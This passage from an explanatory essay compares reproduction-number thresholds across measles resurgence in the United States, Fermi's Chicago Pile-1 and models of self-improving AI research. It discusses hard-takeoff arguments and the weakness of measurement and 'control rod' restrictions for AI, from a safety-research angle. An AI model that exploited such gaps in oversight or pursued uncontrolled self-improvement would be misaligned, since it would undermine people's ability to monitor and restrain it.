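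A population that has had only small clusters of cases may have been above the threshold for years. If no infection arrived from outside, it would never have a large outbreak.

Longer delays also lead to larger outbreaks, because R keeps rising in the meantime. A measles outbreak that happens to start a year after R passes one will on average be larger than one that starts after six months. In the standard epidemic model, an uncontrolled outbreak eventually infects about 18% of a fully susceptible population at R = 1.1 and 31% at R = 1.2. This link between delay and size holds only within one disease. Whooping cough has a longer infectious period than measles, so the same yearly fall in vaccination would cause earlier and larger outbreaks of whooping cough than of measles.

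The third consequence is that returning vaccination to its level just before the outbreak may not bring R back below one, because R may have passed one much earlier. Suppose a patient would infect 15 others in a population without immunity. R is then one when 93.3% of people are immune. If immunity falls from that level by half a percentage point a year and the outbreak comes four years later, R has reached 1.3. Restoring the previous year's immunity would lower it only to about 1.2.

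### Measles in the United States

Measles has an R of about 12 to 18 in a population without immunity, according to *The Periodically Correlated Components of Measles in New York City* (2026), so each percentage point of immunity lost adds 0.12 to 0.18 to R. The United States eliminated the disease in 2000, which means that no chain of transmission in the country lasted a year or more. The usual target for keeping it out is 95% coverage with two doses of vaccine.

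*The 2025 United States Measles Crisis* reports that measles vaccination coverage among kindergarten children fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.7% in 2023–24. KFF's *Measles Elimination Status* gives a figure of 92.4% for children who entered kindergarten in 2025, with states ranging from 75.2% in Idaho to 98.9% in West Virginia. Each year's kindergarten class is a little over 1% of the population, so if everyone mixed evenly, a drop in coverage of this size would raise the national R by only about 0.005 a year.

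People do not mix evenly, however, and coverage fell much more steeply in some places. In Gaines County, Texas, kindergarten coverage fell from 92.6% in 2013–14 to 82.0% in 2024–25, according to *Modeling the Impact of MMR Vaccination Strategies on Measles Outbreaks in Texas*. Two doses protect about 97% of recipients, so the share of these children who could catch measles roughly doubled, from 10% to 20%. Even at 10%, R would have been about 1.2 if the children had met only each other and each patient would infect 12 people in a group with no immunity. This calculation is crude because children also meet immune adults. Still, some groups in the county may have been above the threshold a decade before the large outbreak of 2025.

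Measles transmission in the United States looked subcritical up to 2019. Mathis, Clemmons and colleagues (2022), in *Maintenance of Measles Elimination Status in the United States for 20 Years*, analysed 3,873 cases from 2001 to 2019, of which 747 were imported. Of 872 clusters, 69% were single cases and 13% were pairs. They estimated an R of 0.78 from the cluster sizes, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.83. The yearly estimates tended to rise but stayed below one. Their estimates of R for the first case in each cluster, before control measures began, averaged 0.60, but the point estimates for 2013 and 2018 were above one.

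The share of introductions that lead to no further cases barely depends on whether R is above one. With transmission as uneven as Mathis and colleagues estimated, it is 69% at R = 0.78 and 64% at R = 1.1. An average year has fewer than 50 clusters, so chance alone moves the share by more than those five percentage points. Large clusters are more informative. Seven outbreaks with more than 50 cases made up 48% of all cases, and all seven happened in 2013 or later. Mathis and colleagues caution that imported cases may have landed in vulnerable communities more often in those years by chance, which would also have raised the estimates of R.

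Travel restrictions during the pandemic then sharply reduced the number of measles introductions, and the country reported only 15 cases from January 2020 to August 2021. Kindergarten vaccination coverage fell in those years, but there were too few introductions to see the effect in case counts.

The large-scale return of measles to the United States began in January 2025 with two imported cases in Texas, according to a 2026 letter in *The Lancet* whose opening appears in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Will the USA lose its measles elimination status?* (2026). By 17 April 2025 the country had 800 cases, 82% of them from one outbreak in Texas, New Mexico and Oklahoma (Mathis, Raines and colleagues, *Measles Update*, 2025). In December, Utah, Arizona and South Carolina each had more than 100 cases, according to the Center for Health Security's *Measles Risk Assessment* (2025).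 The *Lancet* letter counts 48 outbreaks in 2025 with more than 2,000 cases between them, as cited in Developments Today's *Measles' return is testing a public-health milestone*. That is over 40 cases per outbreak, compared with an average of 19 from 2001 to 2019. The letter's opening reports another 910 cases in the first six weeks of 2026.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Loses Measles Elimination Status After Transmission Exceeds a Year* (2026) reports a 2026 total of 5,412 by 12 November. The table combines these counts with others from the same sources. The August count has no exact date, so the last two rates use the middle of the month.

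| Period | New cases | Cases per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 17 April 2025 | 800 | 7 |
| 18 April to 30 May 2025 | 288 | 7 |
| 31 May to 9 December 2025 | 831 | 4 |
| 10 December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | 1,280 | 20 |
| Mid-February to August 2026 | 1,867 | 10 |
| August to 12 November 2026 | 2,635 | 30 |

### When measles passed the threshold

The *Lancet* letter estimates R from daily measles case counts between January 2025 and February 2026. R was above one on 285 of 376 days, according to *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026), from CIDRAP News, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. The data start too late to show when R rose above one, and the estimates apply to the communities where measles was spreading, which are not typical of the country.

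The table suggests that the national average R stayed close to one. Cases rose about sevenfold between the second half of 2025 and autumn 2026, or about 6% per 11-day generation. But by the letter's count, 6% to 7% of cases since the start of 2025 were imported. If that share still held in 2026, each case led to about 0.99 local cases on average, with control measures in place. Counting the imported cases as local spread would put R at about 1.06, so a small difference in method changes whether the country appears to be above or below the threshold.

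In November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew the measles elimination status of the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. The same measles lineage had circulated continuously in each country for at least 12 months, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). A year is about 33 generations of measles. At the old R of 0.78, at most 3 in 10,000 cases would start a chain of infections lasting that long, so R must have been much closer to one, or above it, where the virus was circulating. However, repeated imports of one lineage can look like a single chain. Mathis and colleagues found the same genetic sequence in 50 separate clusters in 2018 and 2019.

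Mathis and colleagues had pointed out that a country could lose its elimination status in this way if control measures were strong enough to hold R near one but too weak to end transmission. A similar pattern occurred on a smaller scale in New York in 2018 and 2019, when R fell from 6.2 in the first week to around one and stayed there for ten months, with 1,105 cases in total. Canada lost its status in November 2025 but has since interrupted the outbreak responsible, as PAHO's director announced in 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026).

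The best evidence suggests that the national R was below one until at least 2019 and close to one in 2025 and 2026, while some communities had crossed the threshold years earlier. Models had projected a later national crossing. *Assessing the transmissibility and outbreak risk of measles in the United States* projected that R could exceed one within five years if vaccination coverage fell by 10%. In April 2025, a Stanford University model suggested that measles might become endemic again within 25 years at current vaccination rates, according to CIDRAP's *'On the precipice of disaster'*. PAHO declared endemic transmission re-established 19 months later. The model and PAHO may define "endemic" differently, but even with a shared definition, an error of a few hundredths in R can shift the forecast crossing by years when R is near one.

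### Disturbances that fade more slowly

By counting large outbreaks, epidemiologists can detect a crossing only after it has happened. Some hope to predict it using critical slowing down, the tendency of disturbances to fade more slowly near the threshold. Below R = 1, the extra infections from a chance cluster fall to about a third in roughly T/(1 − R), where T is the generation time. For measles, this takes 55 days at R = 0.8 and 220 days at R = 0.95.

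Slower fading makes each week's case count more like the previous week's (higher autocorrelation) and makes the swings in the counts larger (higher variance). In the simplest model with steady introductions, the variance of the number infected is 1/(1 − R) times its average, so the ratio of variance to average rises from 5 at R = 0.8 to 20 at R = 0.95. Researchers can look for these changes without a detailed model of the disease.

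O'Dea and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data, mostly 20 years of weekly counts from a city of ten million. The number of infected people generally gave good estimates of the distance to the threshold. The number of susceptible people did not when R was below one, because after a disturbance that number recovers only at the slow pace of births and deaths. Estimates from case reports were about as accurate as those from the number of infected people, but case reports more often contained too little information for any estimate, especially when many cases went unreported.

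Good estimates require a record much longer than the time a disturbance takes to fade. Such a record is hard to get while R is rising, and the method works worst just before R crosses one. At R = 0.98, for example, a measles disturbance takes about 18 months to fade, but if R rises by 0.015 a year, it reaches the threshold in only 16 months.

Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026), in *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, measured how often the signals give false alarms. They simulated 300 outbreaks for each type and strength of random noise, with R rising steadily past one, and located the jump in infections in each. In the simulations where the jump came after R reached one, they counted a rise in variance and autocorrelation in the period before the jump as a correct alarm, and a rise in the period before R reached one as a false alarm.

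Variance in reported infections was the best warning signal. When noise was weak and proportional to the number infected, variance rose before every jump and gave a false alarm in 26% of simulations. Autocorrelation rose before 62% of jumps, with 48% false alarms, which is not much better than chance. When the noise came from random births, deaths and infections, variance was correct 69% of the time, with 48% false alarms. Signals from simulated social media posts were close to useless under every kind of noise.

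Whether an alarm is false depends on its purpose. R really was approaching one in these simulations, so someone watching for the threshold would have counted a rise before the crossing as correct. By that standard, variance in reported infections missed the approach in roughly half the simulations with random births and deaths, and in about three-quarters of those with weak proportional noise. The test was also hard, because the theory assumes slow change and R climbed from about 0.1 to one in two weeks, less time than an average patient stayed infectious.

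Performance on real outbreaks is much less certain, because these success rates come from simulations in which the researchers knew exactly when R passed one. With real data that date is usually unknown, as it is for American measles, so false alarms are hard to identify. Olajide and colleagues propose reconstructing R from detailed records of past outbreaks and checking the signals against it. They also note that earlier studies disagree on whether variance or autocorrelation is more reliable.

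The method also needs disturbances to observe. Dibble and colleagues suggest that it is most likely to work where introductions are frequent, because a population near the threshold then has a series of small outbreaks whose fading can trigger a warning. Where introductions are rare, the first visible outbreak may already be the large one. The United States had 15 measles cases between January 2020 and August 2021, far too few to show whether disturbances were fading more slowly.

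## The first nuclear reactor, December 1942

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, approached the threshold on purpose and knew within minutes that they had passed it, whereas epidemiologists can only estimate when measles passed it in an American community. The pile was a stack of about 385 tons of graphite and 46 tons of uranium metal and oxide, in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium atoms. As the pile grew, a smaller share of neutrons escaped through its surface, so the reproduction number k rose.

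### Measuring the distance to the threshold

Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who led the experiment, described it in a wartime report that the US government released a decade later. The report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), explains how the team tracked the pile's approach to the threshold. A few uranium atoms constantly split spontaneously, which gives the pile a small, steady supply of neutrons. Below the threshold, each of these neutrons starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − k) neutrons, the same formula as for monkeypox chains. The number of neutrons in the pile therefore settles at a level that rises without limit as k approaches one.

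Every night the team left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. To predict the critical size, at which the reproduction number k would reach one, Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's activity. If the materials were only just good enough for k to reach one in an infinitely large pile, this ratio would stay constant as the pile grew. With better materials, the ratio falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size.

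| Layers | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared divided by activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | Grows without limit | – |

The activity nearly tripled in the three layers before the 54th, which makes it hard to extrapolate directly, but the ratio falls much more evenly. A straight line through its values at layers 25 and 36 reaches zero at about layer 50, and a line through layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at about layer 56, where Fermi put the critical size. The early extrapolations predicted criticality too early, which is the safe direction for an error. Herbert Anderson, who ran the night shift, recalled in an interview published by the Nuclear Museum that the data had pointed to the 51st layer and that the crew had agreed to stop there. He may have been remembering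 one of these earlier estimates.

The team stopped building at layer 57, about one layer past the critical size. During construction, strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the reproduction number, k, below one. With all the cadmium removed, k was about 1.0006.

The team knew where the threshold was because they kept measuring as they built. Calculation alone would not have located it this precisely. The physicists had estimated k for each combination of materials from smaller test piles, and Fermi later concluded that these estimates were too low by 0.003 or 0.004. That error is five to seven times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile exceeded the threshold. According to Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the atomic bomb project, the pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height required by the most cautious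 estimates.

### The last withdrawal of the control rod

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes the events of 2 December 1942 using interviews with people who were there. At 10:37 a.m., Fermi told the physicist George Weil to pull the last control rod out until 13 feet of it remained in the pile. The neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. Weil pulled the rod out further in several steps, and each time the count rose and levelled off again.

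The size of the neutron count was a poor guide to whether the pile was critical. Before lunch, the count set off an automatic safety rod because someone had set the rod's trip level too low. At 2:50 p.m., one withdrawal of the control rod nearly jammed the counters and sent the recorder's pen towards the edge of the paper. The team had to change the scale, although the pile was still subcritical.

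At 3:25 Fermi asked for the control rod to be pulled out another foot and predicted that this time the neutron count would keep climbing. He calculated its rate of rise over a minute, then twice more in the next few minutes. The proportional rate stayed constant, so the growth was exponential and the reproduction number, k, was above one.

The test took several minutes because the neutron count rises at first even when it is going to level off. Fermi reports that the count takes a long time to settle when k is just below 1. Epidemiologists look for the same slowing as R approaches one, but a reactor physicist can hold k constant while waiting for the count to settle.

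### Delayed neutrons

Most of the neutrons from a fission are prompt, which means that they appear almost instantly. In graphite, a prompt neutron takes about a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. About 0.65% of neutrons are delayed. They come from the radioactive fragments of the split atom and appear about 13 seconds later on average. The average generation time is therefore

0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.09 seconds,

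nearly all of it due to the delayed neutrons. At k = 1.0006, the equal-interval formula gives a doubling time of about 100 seconds. The delays vary from less than a second to more than a minute, however, and variation makes growth faster, as it does in epidemics. Taking the spread into account reduces the doubling time to about 75 seconds.

This fits Fermi's report that, with all the cadmium out, the intensity doubled roughly every minute and the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. Relaxation time is normally the time a quantity takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so two minutes corresponds to a doubling time of 83 seconds. Smyth instead defines it as the time to double, which may be why later accounts give the pile's doubling time as two minutes.

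Without delayed neutrons, a pile with the same k would double every 1.2 seconds. The motor-driven regulating rod took 20 seconds to go in, during which the reaction would have grown about 160,000-fold. The safety rods took about two seconds, long enough for the reaction to triple. The table shows how the doubling time changes with k, using standard values for the delays.

| k | Doubling time | Doubling time if all neutrons were prompt |
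|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 75 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 1.003 | 5.5 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| 1.0065 | 0.6 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 1.01 | 0.18 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

When k reaches about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, so the delayed ones no longer limit its speed. Between the first and third rows, the excess of k over one grows elevenfold, but the reaction speeds up about 125-fold. A rise in the reproduction number can therefore also shorten the effective generation time, if the process no longer needs the slow successors to sustain itself.

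Physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory deliberately crossed this second threshold by dropping a slug of uranium compound through a hole in a larger assembly, so that prompt neutrons alone could sustain the reaction for about a hundredth of a second (Baker, Bistline and colleagues, 1945, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*). The number of neutrons grew by a factor of up to 10¹², which is 40 doublings, or one every quarter of a millisecond. The bursts varied considerably in size even under identical conditions, because each one grew from very few neutrons. Measuring k directly in this state would have required a steady reaction, which would have destroyed the equipment, so the physicists extrapolated from slower reactions, with doubling times down to about two seconds.

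Crossing the prompt threshold is not enough to produce an explosion the size of an atomic bomb's. Baker and colleagues expected that a slug stuck inside the assembly would cause a blast equivalent to a few ounces of high explosive. The heat would have forced the material apart and ended the reaction.

### The length and size of the first run

Accounts disagree about how long Chicago Pile-1 ran that afternoon. The usual figure is 28 minutes, from 3:25 to 3:53. The Department of Energy's booklet adds that the accepted time for reaching the threshold is now 3:36, which leaves 17 minutes. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* gives 3:42, and Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives a run of 4.5 minutes at about half a watt. The accounts may differ partly because they start timing at different points, such as the last withdrawal of the control rod, Fermi's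 announcement or full power.

The accounts also differ on what stopped the reaction. Fermi reports that the automatic safety device stopped it at about half a watt, but according to the booklet, he ordered the emergency rod in. Fermi's report was written closer to the event.

The largest estimate of the growth comes from *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025), part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It assumes that the power doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a factor of about 16,000. Fermi's data suggest a much smaller factor. By his formula for power, the pile was already producing about 3 milliwatts at layer 54, and half a watt is only about 175 times that. Just before the last withdrawal, the pile was probably closer to the threshold than it had been at layer 54, and therefore producing more power.

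The reaction probably also took more than two minutes to double. The value of 1.0006 applies with all the cadmium out, and the steps described in the booklet suggest that part of the rod was still in. For one of the control strips, Fermi gives a relaxation time of about four hours at one centimetre beyond the critical position, and the time is inversely proportional to that distance. If Weil's rod behaved similarly, the last foot would have brought k to 1.0002 at most, with a doubling time of at least five minutes. The reaction would then have doubled about five times in 28 minutes, growing about 35-fold.

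Running at half a watt for the whole 28 minutes would have warmed the graphite by about three millionths of a degree. Without neutron counters, nobody in the room could have told that anything was happening. With all the cadmium out and power doubling every 75 seconds, the pile would go from half a watt to 200 watts in 11 minutes and to a megawatt in 26, unless the heat lowered k first. On 12 December the team ran the pile at 200 watts and went no higher, because radiation was reaching people outside the building.

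### The pile as an analogy for AI

Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, used the pile as an analogy in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one AI system would suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) contrasts a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006. Adding one more layer of uranium or withdrawing a control rod another foot can make that difference, and someone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been in danger. Yudkowsky calls the analogy inexact but suggests asking what a self-improving AI's "average neutron multiplication factor" is.

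In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from the following week, Yudkowsky describes how an AI that is improving itself very slowly might cross the threshold by gaining access to far more computing power. Each improvement then runs on more hardware and can lead to more improvements, much as a neutron in a larger pile has more chances to cause a fission. Yudkowsky expects the process either to die out or to accelerate very rapidly, and thinks anything in between is unlikely.

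The pile is evidence that a threshold exists, but not that growth just past it is fast. Suppose the neutron count has settled at k = 0.998, and k then rises to either 0.9994 or 1.0006. With a relaxation time of two minutes and a single average generation time, the count after ten seconds is 1.2 times its old level in the first case and 1.4 times in the second. After one minute it is 1.9 and 3.8 times the old level, and after ten minutes 3.3 and 640 times. The difference becomes enormous, but it takes minutes to develop, so Weil had time to move the rod by hand. A reader's comment under *Hard Takeoff* raises the related objection that the equation for exponential growth allows any growth rate, so the argument needs an estimate of the rate.

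This analogy concerns a single pile, which does little until it reaches critical mass and then reacts much faster than people assembled it. That description fits a prompt chain reaction better than it fits Chicago Pile-1, whose reaction took minutes to double. People sometimes confuse the analogy with one about the sudden jump in the power of explosives in 1945, from TNT to bombs 4,500 times as potent. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, written for the research group AI Impacts, points out that the two are unrelated. The jump happened because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and it has no obvious counterpart in AI.

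*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* uses the story mainly to argue about safety. The experiment lacked most of what people now consider safety measures, and it avoided disaster because Fermi understood the reaction in advance. He knew about delayed neutrons and stayed well below the second threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that he could have been wrong. If some unknown effect had raised k to 1.02 as the reaction intensified, the pile would have doubled about every twentieth of a second. A surprise of this kind occurred in the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, which was about three times as powerful as predicted because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that AI is more dangerous than the pile was, because researchers understand AI far less well than Fermi understood his reactor.

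### Theory, measurement and control in AI research

Fermi's success depended on a theory of the reaction, a way to measure k and a rod that could lower it. The equivalents in AI research are all much weaker.

The theory of the pile was quantitative from early on. Anderson, in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, recalls that Fermi's group wrote up a first measurement of how readily neutrons split uranium only two weeks after observing fission. Because neutrons are all alike, physicists can count a neutron's successors without deciding how much each one matters. Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that improvements to AI are all different, since a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. In *Hard Takeoff*, he doubts that any mathematics could predict the course of such a process. Researchers have since built models with a reproduction number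 for AI research, but the results depend on quantities that nobody has measured well.

This weakens the analogy as an argument for a sudden jump. One reader commented under *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that Fermi trusted a precise model and turned out to be right, which does little to show that Hanson's model is wrong. Another replied that Hanson had no precise model, only a rough line through a few historical events.

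Fermi could take exponential growth in the neutron count as a sign that k was above one because spontaneous fission supplied neutrons at a steady rate. Without a self-sustaining reaction, the count would have levelled off. AI research has no such steady input. Companies have been adding researchers and computing power for years, so progress can grow exponentially without any feedback from AI. Exponential growth is therefore not evidence that R has passed one. Researchers would have to separate AI's contribution from everything else that is growing, and AI companies have only begun to try.

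Fermi could also repeat the measurement. Weil moved the rod, the team waited for the count to settle, and they could put the rod back. To do the same, an AI company would have to hold its staff and computing power fixed, vary how much AI contributes to research, and wait for the resulting improvements to lead to further improvements. How long that takes depends on the generation time of AI research, which is uncertain.

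A company has something like a control rod, since it can restrict the use of AI in its own research or give that research less computing power. But any one of Fermi's cadmium strips was enough to make the pile subcritical, and the team had tested this before they needed it. Nobody has shown how far a given restriction would lower R for AI research, and a restriction at one company would leave research at other companies running.

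## Models of AI research that feeds on itself

Nobody can yet measure how far AI research is from the threshold, as Fermi could for his pile, but recent models show what R would depend on and how fast progress would speed up once R passed one. In one model, the feedback loop sustains itself for almost five years while the pace of progress hardly changes.

### Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research

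Burtsev's model, published in August 2026, covers the whole system that produces new AI, including human researchers, AI tools, computers and testing. Its central variable, capability (x), measures how much more cheaply AI can do a fixed set of research tasks than it could at the start, with quality and prices held constant. The scale is logarithmic, so equal increases in x represent equal percentage cuts in cost.

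More capable AI can speed up later research. The recursive gain, a, is how large this effect would be if researchers could make full use of the AI's help. In practice, some of the gain is lost because the AI's proposals may fail testing, wait for a human reviewer or never make it into the next system. The fraction of the gain that remains is χ, which Burtsev calls operational closure. It can be high even when many people are involved, as long as they evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently.

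Two more quantities weaken or slow the feedback. The difficulty of research, σ, is the rate at which further improvements become harder to find as capability rises. The delay, τ, is the time before an improvement speeds up research, which can include the time a company needs to train and test a new model.

The reproduction number compares the gain that survives with the rise in difficulty:

R = χa / σ.

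Suppose capability rises by 0.01, a is 3 and half of the gain survives. Research then becomes 1.5% more productive. If σ is 2, the same rise makes further progress 2% harder, so R is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the improvement does not fully replace itself.

The speed of progress also depends on the baseline productivity of research, which includes money, staff and computing power. This quantity does not appear in the formula for R. A company that doubles its research staff will progress faster, but in this model it gets no closer to the threshold. The speed of progress alone therefore does not show whether it is subcritical or supercritical.

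### What grows above the threshold

Capability rises on both sides of the threshold. R determines what happens to a small disturbance. Imagine two identical companies, one of which happens to find an extra improvement. If R is below one, its lead shrinks over time, because it faces harder problems than its rival and the help from its better AI does not make up for them. If R is above one, the lead grows. With v for the speed at which capability is rising, the lead ξ follows the equation

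dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vσR ξ(t − τ).

An epidemic with a fixed incubation period follows the same equation. The lead corresponds to the number of infectious people. They recover at rate vσ, and the people they infect become infectious after a delay τ. The average generation time is therefore τ + 1/(vσ), which can be much longer than the development cycle.

In Burtsev's baseline, v is 1/24 per year, σ is 2 and τ is half a year. That makes vσ equal to 2/24 per year and the generation time 12.5 years, only six months of which is the delay. Just above the threshold, the growth rate of the lead is approximately

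vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ).

At R = 1.2, the growth rate is 1.6% a year. As research gets faster, the growth rate approaches ln(R)/τ, the formula for an epidemic in which all intervals are equal. The delay τ then sets the speed, and adding researchers no longer helps.

| Speed of research | Generation time | Doubling time of a small lead at R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.5 years | 44 years |
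| Ten times the baseline | 1.7 years | 6 years |
| Fast-research limit | 0.5 years | 1.9 years |

An R of 1.2 would be unremarkable for a respiratory disease with a five-day generation time, and cases would double in about 19 days. For AI research with the baseline values, the same R would take decades to have a noticeable effect.

### Four scenarios

Burtsev measures capability, x, on a scale from 0, the current level, to 1, the limit of current research methods. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a specified set of tasks, is at 0.5, and superintelligence is at 0.8. Difficulty is σ = 2/(1 − x), which rises without limit as x approaches 1. The fraction of the gain that survives starts at one half and rises towards one. Without feedback, the model reaches AGI after 24 years, a figure Burtsev chose to match surveys in which the median expert expected AGI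 around 2050.

The scenarios differ only in the recursive gain. The columns for R in the table follow from the model's formulas.

| Scenario | Gain, a | Highest R | Capability at which R is above one | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | Never | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | Never | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
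| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In the weakly supercritical scenario, R starts at 0.75 and passes one after almost three years. It peaks at 1.06 and falls below one again after nearly eight years, about five years before the model reaches AGI. Solving the equations for the period when R is above one shows that the speed of progress changes by only about 1%, so a chart of capability over these years would look like a straight line. A small lead grows by less than 2% over the same period.

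The feedback still nearly halves the time to AGI, mainly by preventing a slowdown. At the end of the supercritical period, the speed of progress is 94% of its starting value, whereas rising difficulty would have cut it to 58% without feedback. An observer would see no upturn, and would need to know how much progress should have slowed to notice the effect of the feedback.

Faster research doesn't solve this problem. If R stayed at 1.2 until AGI, a small lead would grow by at most a third by then, however fast the research went. This is because faster research shortens the time to AGI by as much as it speeds up the feedback. If research were ten times faster than in the baseline, the model would reach AGI in 2.4 years even without feedback, which is less than half the time a small lead takes to double at R = 1.2. So in the model, the second quiet period can easily last until AGI if R stays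 near one.

These numbers are illustrative, because researchers have no direct estimates of the gain, the surviving fraction or how difficulty rises. Burtsev therefore chose values that produce a range of outcomes. The years in the table are not forecasts, and a much earlier baseline date for AGI would shorten all of them. The conclusion that a loop with R just above one is hard to see depends much less on the chosen values.

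R can also change suddenly. A scientific breakthrough might raise the limit of what research can achieve from 1 to 1.5. If this happened at a capability of 0.3 in the weakly supercritical scenario, R would jump from about 1.0 to 1.7. So even if one episode of growth goes unnoticed, the next may not be as mild.

R can be above one across a group of laboratories even when it is below one at each, because laboratories learn from each other's publications, hire each other's staff and use the same tools. Suppose that each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory is subcritical on its own, but together they have an R of 1.1. Burtsev simulates three such laboratories with strong exchange between them, and they reach AGI in 9.75 years, sooner than in the weakly supercritical scenario.

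### Telling feedback apart from ordinary progress

AI feedback differs from an epidemic mainly in its starting point. COVID-19 began from zero, so a single confirmed infection without a travel link was good evidence of local spread. Growing staff and computing power already bring large gains in AI, so the improvement is easy to see, but the part due to feedback is hard to distinguish.

The detection level therefore depends on how accurately researchers can predict progress without feedback. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showing that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The true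 pace could therefore be about 20% faster or slower than the central estimate. If feedback accounted for a tenth of this progress, the measurement would be too imprecise to show it, even if researchers knew the exact pace without feedback.

Suppose feedback at first adds 1% to the pace of progress and this contribution doubles every year. The contribution would take more than four years to reach 20%. By then a careful observer might notice that progress had sped up, but would still have to rule out other causes.

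An upturn could have many other causes. Over 2019 to 2025 as a whole, the time horizon doubled every 196 days, so progress has already sped up once. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more computing power for the rest. A change in either could produce an upturn without any help from AI. Nobody can trace every improvement in an AI system to the person or program responsible, the way epidemiologists can often trace an imported measles case to a traveller.

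Burtsev therefore recommends measuring the parts of the loop directly instead of looking for a bend in a benchmark chart. Researchers would need to measure how much a better AI speeds up the next round of research, how much of that help carries over to the next system, and how much harder the research has become.

### The economists' condition

Economists have approached the same threshold with a slightly different question: would progress keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing? Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition uses elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. It is a product of three terms:

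return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

Algorithmic efficiency is high when training an AI to a given capability takes little computing power. The return to research is the growth rate of this efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff and computing power. The other two terms describe the rest of the feedback loop, in which more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort.

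The product plays the same role as R. If Burtsev's x is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, both conditions compare the gain from feedback with the rise in difficulty, and they have exactly the same threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from published data. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, so they set the return to research at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so the third term is 6.5. The product exceeds one if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

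Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on a self-reported fourfold gain in productivity at Anthropic, the AI company, while its models gained 16 points. That makes the product about 0.56, well below the threshold. They think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, which would make the true product even lower.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect of each point to be rising. If it had risen steadily from zero, the latest points would each have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. The estimate also depends heavily on the first term. One of the studies they cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the product is about 1.2. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the product.

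In a note for METR, two of the researchers call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Given the available data, the product could plausibly be above or below one.

### Returns to research after full automation

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave an earlier condition in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider a future in which AI does all AI research on a fixed amount of hardware, and define r as the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one.

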